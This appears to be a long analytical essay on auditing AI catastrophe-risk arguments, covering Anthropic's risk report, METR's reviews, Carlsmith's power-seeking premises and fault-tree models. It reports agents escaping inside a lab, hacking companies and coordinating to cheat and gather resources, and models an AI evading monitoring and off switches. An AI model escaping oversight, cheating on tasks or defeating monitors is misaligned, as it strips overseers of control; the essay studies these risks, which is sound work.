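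### An audit of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. This is a good argument to audit because the report divides it into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The next three concern how misaligned the models are. The fifth and sixth are that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered the right threats, which is the sort of premise authors usually leave unstated. The eighth is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

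METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

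The audit kept the conclusion that risk was low but changed the reasons for it. If alignment training made the models safe, the argument might also apply to their successors. If the models were safe because their capabilities were limited, the argument gets weaker with every improvement and eventually fails, even if nobody makes a mistake. Two of the limitations Anthropic lists concern capabilities: the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their capabilities might change suddenly as it builds larger ones.

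An auditor could further examine the third claim, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It says two of these show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Concluding that it is "very unlikely" requires the premise that the four would not all mislead for the same reason. A model's ability to recognise tests might cast doubt on more than one of them, and Anthropic lists unexpectedly common test recognition as another limitation.

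Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent but could do little to check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

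METR had far more access when it audited a different section of the same report, on the danger that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers of that audit therefore have to trust METR on much of the evidence, whereas readers of the first could at least follow a public argument.

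### How audits go wrong

Nemeth's experiments suggest that dissent can fail by becoming a ritual. During the Vietnam War, the American official George Ball argued repeatedly and sincerely against escalation. James Thomson, who then worked in the White House, wrote in 1968 that colleagues came to treat Ball as their resident devil's advocate. This let Ball feel he had done his duty and his colleagues feel they had listened, while the policy continued. Sincere dissent evidently isn't enough if nobody has to answer the objections.

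Auditors may also share the premises of the argument they are auditing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. The essay quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). This partly addresses the concern about METR's power but not its closeness to Anthropic, which working in the company's offices may increase.

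METR's reviews were unflattering, so its ties do not seem to have silenced it. Shared beliefs are probably the bigger problem for a premise audit. People who choose to work on AI risk, at a company or at an evaluator, are likely to agree about which dangers deserve attention, and an auditor rarely questions a premise that seems obvious to everyone involved. Anthropic also had its model Claude review the risk assessment. A language model can spot gaps in an argument, but this argument was about whether models like Claude were safe, and a reader who doubted that would have no reason to trust Claude's review.

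Another common failure is to list many objections without ranking them, which lets authors answer the easy ones and appear to have dealt with the rest. Published alignment research has a related weakness. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten papers and found that nine discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, and only one person did the coding. Still, authors are apparently quite willing to list their own doubts, which takes little effort when nobody checks which ones matter.

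Some arguments are also too vague to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies' claims about risk is premature because the companies don't usually make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims are an improvement, but terms like "somewhat likely" and "low" are still vague enough that authors and auditors could agree on a sentence while disagreeing about the risk.

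### An audit protocol

The procedures fit together reasonably well, because each covers something that another leaves out. One way to combine them is as follows.

1. **The authors prepare the argument.** They supply a map of it, the evidence for each premise, and a probability for the conclusion.
2. **Someone else chooses the auditors.** Four to six should be enough. At least one should sincerely reject the conclusion, one should accept it for different reasons, and one should come from another field. None should need the authors' permission to publish.
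3. **The auditors work alone.** Each does a key assumptions check and a premortem before seeing the authors' list of limitations or the other auditors' notes.
4. **The auditors combine and rank their findings.** They drop any premise that fails the denial test. For each of the others, every auditor estimates how likely it is to be false and how much the conclusion would change if it were, much as the reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his premises. They submit the five that matter most, and put the rest in an appendix.
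5. **The authors answer all five in writing.** They can show that the argument doesn't need the premise, give evidence for it, or weaken the conclusion. If they can do none of these, they must mark the premise as open and name a signpost that would count against it.
6. **The auditors respond.** They record whether each answer changed their estimates, and both sides publish.

The requirement that authors answer is the part of an audit that ordinary criticism most often lacks. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, came close to meeting it. METR (2026) published its original review with an updated one that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained the differences, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved.

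The table shows what auditors might submit on the two short arguments from the start of this section, with one premise from each side that would probably rank near the top.

| | "Today's models passed their safety tests, so the next ones will be safe" | "Nobody knows how to align a superintelligent AI, so building one will be a catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated premise | The next models will resemble today's in the ways that matter for safety | Nobody will learn how to align such a system before someone builds it |
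| Result of the denial test | Without it, the test results say little about the next models | Without it, today's ignorance says little about the future |
| Main objection | Today's models may be safe only because they are not capable enough to do great harm | AI may speed up alignment research as well as everything else |
| An answer that would help | Safety results that held up through several large gains in capability | Evidence that alignment research is falling behind despite help from AI |
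| An answer that would not | More tests of today's models | More proof that the problem is unsolved today |

The answers that authors find easiest to give are useless, since they repeat the stated premise with more evidence. Both arguments also depend on an unstated premise about how quickly safety research advances compared with capabilities.

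## Multiplying the probabilities of the premises

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at over 10%, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate one. A bare figure is also hard to dispute, because someone who thinks the chance is 1% can't tell from it whether the disagreement is about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control, or how well people will respond.

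Decomposition splits one probability into estimates of the steps that lead to the outcome, so people can more easily find where they disagree by comparing their figures for each step. The best-known example for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking systems, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, persuasion or hacking. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gives each a probability,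 assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
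| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation uses the chain rule for conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given":

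P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

With Carlsmith's figures, the product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The chain rule is a theorem that holds however closely the premises are related, so if the answer is wrong, either the figures are wrong or the premises leave something out.

Carlsmith's 20% doubt about incentives comes mostly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the work without any of them planning or understanding power. He is least sure about the third premise. Alignment is hard because developers select systems for how they behave without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, but training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and tests would probably catch many problems before release. His main doubts about the fourth premise are that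 smaller failures would probably warn people first, that the misaligned systems might be too limited in their abilities or too short-term in their goals to do a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas), and that companies have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake. On the fifth, he thinks the step from that much damage to the loss of all human power is very large, but that a world with that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

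Small changes to the figures can change the result a lot because the figures are multiplied together. Raising every figure by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives 13%. Lowering them all by ten gives 1.6%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 40% over 50% for the difficulty of alignment, yet choices of that size produce an eightfold range. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, his result ran from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

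### What events have settled

By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%, though the note he added to his report has no new figures for the premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance of frontier AI destroying or disempowering humanity in double digits. That outcome is broader than the one in his report, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable.

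Events since then have made the estimates for the first two premises out of date. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state. They say that in May agents broke loose inside OpenAI and got onto the internet, and that by July some were hacking other companies. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The three campaign against building superintelligence, but OpenAI and Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked, have both published accounts of the July incident. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Axios that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". One could still argue about whether any current system fully meets Carlsmith's definition, but with 44 years left until 2070, 65% is now far too low. The incentives to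 build such systems are also clear, since programmers already use agents to automate hours of work.

Setting the probabilities of the first two premises to 1 and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. This matches his later estimate only by coincidence, because he raised that estimate before any of these events.

The 10% estimate is also out of date, because APS systems are arriving early in the period before 2070. The figures for the later premises were already conditional on these systems arriving by 2070, so their arrival alone shouldn't change those figures. The early date matters because Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty relied partly on there being up to 50 years to make progress. It also leaves more time before 2070 for something to go wrong. On the other hand, the incidents of 2026 drew a lot of attention and did far less than a trillion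 dollars of damage, so they could turn out to be the warnings that Carlsmith hoped would prevent larger failures.

### What the reviewers' figures reveal

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and the public results table lists twelve reviewers. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77% because of differences in the probabilities they gave the separate premises.

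Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both later worked at OpenAI, gave probabilities for each premise. Aschenbrenner's multiply to about 0.5% and Kokotajlo's to about 44%, which is 84 times as much. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each premise. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives each premise a share of the gap. Using base 2 measures each share in doublings.

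| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Ratio | Doublings | Share of gap (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25% | 77% | 3.1 | 1.6 | 25% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 14% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Disempowerment | 20% | 95% | 4.8 | 2.2 | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 98% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 15% |
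| All six | 0.52% | 44% | 84 | 6.4 | 100% |

Disempowerment and timelines account for 60% of the gap. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct failures fairly easily, with help from other AI systems, cybersecurity and control over computing power, unless takeoff was explosive or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Kokotajlo thought people might never get a suitable warning and would respond poorly if they did. A debate between them about how hard alignment is would have addressed a seventh of their disagreement.

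Events have since settled most of the argument about timelines. If the probabilities of the first two premises are set to 1, Aschenbrenner's figures multiply to 2.6% and Kokotajlo's to 63%, which is still a 24-fold difference.

Decomposition also shows when people agree by accident. In 2021, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, but thought high-impact failures were 95% likely if the first three premises were true. The reviewer gave 90% for arrival and 10% for high-impact failures. If the first two premises are assigned a probability of 1, the risk rises to 21% on Wallace's figures (he gave none for the last premise) and 5% on the reviewer's. News that those two premises were true should therefore have raised Wallace's estimate much more than the reviewer's.

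The philosopher David Thorstad has the lowest total in the table. He gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment, and those two figures account for 84% of the logarithmic gap between him and Carlsmith. He has since argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the claim that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes that version. Even if he is right, justifying a figure as low as 0.1% requires the further premise that a claim nobody has established is very unlikely to be true.

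The logarithms are a limited guide to disagreement. They reflect only the six figures a reviewer wrote down, and the reviewer's overall view may differ from the product of those figures. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, one and a half times his product. The shares also treat the premises as separate, although a single background belief, such as one about how competent governments are, may influence several figures.

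### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. It had selected them for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions. They first made forecasts alone, then worked as a team on a shared platform where they could challenge one another. They last updated their answers in May 2023, and Good Judgment took the median answer to each question.

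| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to all three premises about whether AI will be powerful and hard to align, and the product of their three figures is twice his. So their doubts about catastrophe don't come from expecting AI to be weak or easy to align, as people often assume of doubters. They differ from him on the later premises, most of all on whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the loss of all human power, where his figure is eight times theirs.

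Carlsmith said the results had changed his view somewhat but not much. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower figures than his, the written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust the superforecasters on questions decades away. The last reason depends on the premise that skill at short-range forecasting is less useful for long-range questions, which is plausible but hard to check.

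Asked directly for the probability that all six premises were true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%. Their medians for the separate premises multiply to 0.2%. It's tempting to conclude that multiplying made their estimate five times too low, but medians need not multiply even when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people estimate two premises:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
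|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Multiplying the medians gives 4%, but the median of the individual products is 18%. With different numbers, the product of the medians can be the higher of the two. Finding out whether multiplying lowers people's estimates requires comparing each person's product with that person's direct answer. Good Judgment asked forecasters in its survey whether the two differed.

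The estimate also depends on the deadline. In a supplementary question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. They gave a 40% chance of AGI arriving by 2070, so their answers imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. Their 1% estimate only covers the period up to 2070, so quoting it as "the risk from AI" leaves out anything that might happen later.

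### Premises hidden in the multiplication

For the product of six figures to equal the risk, four more claims have to be true:

- Each figure is properly conditional on all the earlier premises.
- The same kind of catastrophe can't happen by another route.
- Everyone who gives a figure understands the premises in the same way.
- The last step is a question of fact, like the others.

The first claim is the target of the best-known objection to the method.

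### The multiple-stage fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy is the alleged error of getting too low a probability by multiplying the probabilities of many steps without conditioning each one properly on the earlier ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it, and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Carlsmith of it in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and arrived at a very low probability.

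Conditioning is harder than it sounds, because a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true and consider what else is probably true of that world before estimating the next premise. Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies and governments will be careless about AI. Each of three bad events has a 90% chance if they are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful. Each event then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those chances gives 12.5%. But if the first event happens, people are probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance. If both happen, the third has an 89% chance. The chance of all three is therefore 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, which is nearly three times the naive answer.

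People may also hesitate to give a probability near 100%, even when it is warranted. Soares points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by staying near 50% on each of n steps will get a result near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, which made Soares suspect that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

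Carlsmith anticipated this problem, and his report includes a version with three premises. Their probabilities are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He says he tried to keep all his versions consistent, so the match is weaker evidence against the charge than it would be if he had reached the figures independently.

His main reply is that some conclusions really do require many things to be true. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Splitting that prediction into parts and multiplying their probabilities is correct. Condensing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much it requires, so the skill lies in finding the divisions the argument really has. If one underlying fact drives several premises, it should become a premise itself. In the Silver case, that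 premise would have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

Carlsmith is right that multiplying isn't a fallacy in itself, but he accepted part of the criticism. He told Soares he was thinking of revising his figure for the fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment may be more closely linked than he had allowed. Raising that figure from 40% to 60% would increase the overall probability from 5% to nearly 8%.

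The few comparisons for individuals suggest that the format has a modest effect. Soares's rough figures gave 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Multiplying Kokotajlo's probabilities gave 44%, while his overall estimate was 65%. Both gaps are in the direction that the fallacy predicts, but neither is larger than a factor of 1.5. Soares and Carlsmith differ by a factor of about 17 on the three-premise version, so most of their disagreement must be about AI rather than the format. Soares and Kokotajlo already believed the fallacy was real and may have corrected for it, so the effect could be larger for others.

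Poor conditioning can also make an estimate too high. For example, a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into strict controls, which would make disempowerment less likely. Sceptics can commit the same fallacy. They might argue that a dangerous AI must get past five checkpoints, each with a 50% chance of stopping it, and so has about a 3% chance of getting past them all. But a system that got past the first four is probably very capable, or its overseers are very careless, so the fifth is unlikely to stop it.

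### Other routes, and the case for survival

Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. People might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that nobody wanted to deploy might get out. The agents that reached the internet from inside OpenAI show that this second route is realistic. He added a percentage point or two for such cases, and told Soares that he didn't think they made up anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, including them would less than double his 5% estimate. His estimate excludes misuse of AI by people and forms of misalignment that don't involve seeking power.

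Soares thinks the problem goes deeper. In this format, catastrophe requires every premise to be true and survival requires only one to be false, but he thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that handles it competently. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith had also written a positive version of his argument, which concludes that people avoid catastrophe, but Soares objects that survival in that version still requires only one of the listed things to go well.

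Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. People might cope with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He admits the same weakness in his own argument. Each product leaves out other routes to its outcome, so it gives only a lower bound on that outcome's probability. If meeting all three conditions guaranteed survival, the chance of survival would be at least 22.5%, while Carlsmith's figures put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more. Together, these bounds allow any risk from 5% to 77.5%.

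Comparing the two calculations raises the more precise question of how often humanity would survive if at least one of Soares's conditions failed. On his illustrative figures, at least one fails 77.5% of the time. Humanity would have to survive about 94% of those cases for the total risk to be only 5%, and almost none of them for it to be 77%. Neither man gives a figure for this survival rate, and neither of these two is obviously right.

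Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report and put the risk at 30%, made a related complaint about framing. He thinks people should ask how the world could reach a stable state where nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity, just as players of a strategy board game think about which positions would make them confident of winning. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to picture a particular system and ask whether it would succeed, so they forget how many developers there will be. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that disempowers everyone, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. Real developers copy one another's methods and safeguards, so their chances aren't independent and the true figure would probably be lower, but people can still easily underrate the number of attempts.

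Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of a good future would involve too many other issues, including misuse, other existential risks and futures that are merely mediocre. He agreed that avoiding catastrophe requires a state in which no developer deploys such a system, and that his report could have emphasized this more. Lifland's narrower version, about which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe, avoids most of Carlsmith's objection. An auditor could ask for both calculations and check where they conflict. A model with several routes, such as a fault tree, can show both in one diagram.

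### Do the reviewers mean the same thing?

Comparing reviewers premise by premise assumes that they are judging the same claims. Ben Garfinkel, who put the risk at 0.4%, praised Carlsmith's report for its clarity but wrote in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that he was unsure what would count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Extinction clearly would, but he asked about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains come to dominate the economy. Carlsmith replied that if the emulations held nearly all the power, the answer would depend on whether they counted as human and how far people had intended the change. He said a takeover through voluntary trade would be an edge case if most people would have rejected it on reflection.

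A reviewer who counts gradual, peaceful loss of influence as disempowerment will give the fifth premise a higher probability than one who pictures a conquest, even if they expect the same events. Garfinkel thought it might matter a great deal whether an "AI system" is a single model or a large collection of parts that together do the work of a company. Soares said he was using his own concept of a dangerous system instead of Carlsmith's. The superforecasters gave an 80% probability to APS systems by 2070 but 40% to AGI by the same date, and the two definitions may not differ enough to explain the gap.

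Misunderstandings of this kind make the log-ratio shares less reliable. Before comparing figures, reviewers could classify the same ten short scenarios as disempowerment or not. If they disagree about the scenarios, part of the gap in their figures comes from using the word "disempowerment" differently.

### A last step that is partly ethical

The final premise, unlike the other five, requires a value judgment. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity, so people who agreed that AI systems had permanently taken power from humans would still have to decide how bad the resulting future was. Carlsmith gives 95% and says he hasn't thought about it very much. Aschenbrenner gives 50%, because he expects the systems' values to be only subtly wrong and possibly better than human ones. The superforecasters'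 median is 40%.

This premise is partly a prediction about what the systems would do with their power and partly a judgment about what matters. A good forecasting record is little help with that judgment, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to the superforecasters on this premise than on the others. He doesn't claim that humans have a right to rule over AI systems forever. He thinks sharing power with them may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately.

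Reporting the product of the first five premises' probabilities separately would be clearer. This product is the probability that people permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070, which is 5.4% on Carlsmith's figures, 1.0% on Aschenbrenner's, 44% on Kokotajlo's and 0.5% on the superforecasters' medians. Without the last premise, the gap between Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo falls from a factor of 84 to a factor of 43. Readers can then apply their own view of how bad that outcome would be.

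## Fault trees, Bayesian networks and the accuracy of decomposed estimates

A chain of multiplied premises describes one route to a catastrophe, but a fault tree can show many. Engineers use these diagrams to work out how something like a nuclear plant could fail. The outcome goes at the top, and the events that could cause it branch out below.

Gates connect each level to the one above. At an AND gate, everything below has to happen. At an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough. If the events are independent, so that one makes the others no more or less likely, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate it is easiest to work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1:

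P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a sceptic wants to estimate the chance that a company will permanently lose control of a powerful AI system. Her tree, with invented figures, has two routes under an OR gate:

- **Escape:** the system tries to escape oversight (20%), monitoring misses the attempt (10%) and the off switch fails (10%). These are under an AND gate, so the route has a probability of 0.2%.
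- **Handover:** the company hands over so many decisions that it can't take them back (2%).

The total is 1 − 0.998 × 0.98, or 2.2%. A colleague then points out that someone could steal a copy of the system and run it without safeguards, and puts the chance at 3%. Adding this raises the total to 5.1%, more than double the original estimate, even though every figure on the original tree may have been right.

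Another colleague notices that the monitoring and the off switch run on the same computer network. Suppose half of each safeguard's 10% failure rate comes from the system breaking into that network, which would disable both. The chance that both fail then rises from 1% to 5.3%, which makes escape about five times as likely and brings the total to 5.9%.

Shared causes matter most at AND gates. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time could fail together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time, depending on how closely their failures are linked. Links between the routes matter much less at this tree's OR gate, where the total ranges from 3%, if the rarer routes happen only alongside theft, to 6.1%, if no two routes happen together. Someone checking a fault tree should therefore look for shared causes under the AND gates and missing branches under the OR gates.

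*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a shared cause of failure at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai) raises the same problem for AI safety. Developers increasingly combine several alignment techniques because no single one is reliable, but this helps much less if the techniques fail under the same conditions.

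Engineers also use fault trees to find "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the outcome. The sceptic's final tree has three: theft alone, handover alone, and an escape attempt combined with the failure of both safeguards. Anyone arguing that the company will keep control has to address all three.

### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, such as the one AMTAIR made from Carlsmith's essay, arrows lead to each event from its direct causes, and a table gives the event's probability for every combination of them. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the project's documentation, gives the formula that combines the tables:

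P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ)

The chain rule behind Carlsmith's calculation conditions each event on all the earlier ones. A Bayesian network conditions each event only on its direct causes, which are the events with arrows leading to it. A complete description of six yes-or-no events takes 63 probabilities, but a network takes at most 19 if no event has more than two direct causes.

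This saving depends on a premise for every missing arrow, which is that once we know an event's direct causes, learning about other earlier events doesn't change its probability. These premises are especially easy to overlook because they appear on the diagram only as blank space.

Bayesian networks can also be used to reason from effects to causes. In the earlier example of companies and governments that may be careless about AI, the first bad event raises the probability that they are careless from 50% to 90%. This makes the second event more likely, although neither event causes the other. Someone using the network to interpret an incident can see how much of the change in the probability of another event comes from what they learned about people from it.

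### Ranking the premises

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect a result most. The simplest version varies one input at a time across its plausible range, keeps the others fixed, and records how much the result changes. The example below applies this to the sceptic's final tree, which gives 5.9%. Both the estimates and the ranges are invented.

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Resulting chance of losing control |
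|---|---|---|---|
| The system tries to escape | 20% | 5% to 50% | 5.2% to 7.4% |
| Both safeguards fail | 5.3% | 1% to 10% | 5.1% to 6.8% |
| Irreversible handover | 2% | 0.5% to 10% | 4.5% to 13.6% |
| Theft | 3% | 1% to 6% | 4.0% to 8.8% |

Handover has the lowest estimate of the four, but it matters most because the sceptic is very unsure about it and there is no safeguard against it. An argument about whether AI systems will try to escape would leave most of her uncertainty unresolved.

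The ranking is only as reliable as the ranges chosen for the inputs. In a plain chain such as Carlsmith's, raising any figure by a tenth of its value raises the product by a tenth, so the ranking depends entirely on how unsure people are about each premise. Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of changing several together. Raising the first two inputs to the top of their ranges separately adds 1.5 and 0.9 percentage points, but raising both together adds 3.8. The sceptic could not have discovered the possibility of theft through any sensitivity analysis of her first tree.

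### Models of AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one family of scenarios. In these, an AI improves itself, or builds better successors, until the result is far more intelligent than people and could take over the world. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
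2. Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Short arguments for catastrophe usually leave out the fifth condition. Some writers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative for its own reasons, and anyone who expects a catastrophe has to assume that it wouldn't, or at least not in time. Barrett and Baum also state a premise that many people would reject, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. They adopt it as a starting point without endorsing it.

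Lower down, the tree has many OR gates. For example, an attempt to give an AI safe goals can fail because the theory is wrong, programmers implement it badly or an adversary interferes. The diagrams also show where interventions such as review boards or safety research could help.

In some places Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before an AI starts improving itself: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to correction, and anything else. If any one of these is enough for safety, safety fails only when all four fail, so the gate should be AND. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any one of them fails, so the gate should be OR. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability.

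The choice of gate can affect the result far more than the figures do. If each of four measures has an independent 30% chance of failing, the overall probability of failure is 0.8% with an AND gate and 76% with an OR gate. Gates are also easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, and then restate this as requiring *both*. With a 30% chance of each failure, the OR version gives 51% and the AND version gives 9%. The AND version makes more sense, because a superintelligence that stays contained can't take over.

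Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. Their tree also leaves out routes to catastrophe that don't involve a self-improving superintelligence, such as gradual handover.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much broader map. The project began with Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of disagreements and expanded it by reviewing the literature and talking to experts. The map covers analogies with other technologies and with evolution, paths to highly capable AI, takeoff, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, and the effects of safety research. These feed into several failure modes, which *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* describes as the model's main outputs. They include a sudden seizure of power and a gradual loss of control without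 one.

MTAIR's main contribution was to show how the disagreements depend on one another. Whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors, which affects how fast takeoff could be and therefore the risk. So two people who argue about takeoff speed may actually disagree about agency. The software could handle probabilities, but the team postponed most of the work of collecting them from experts.

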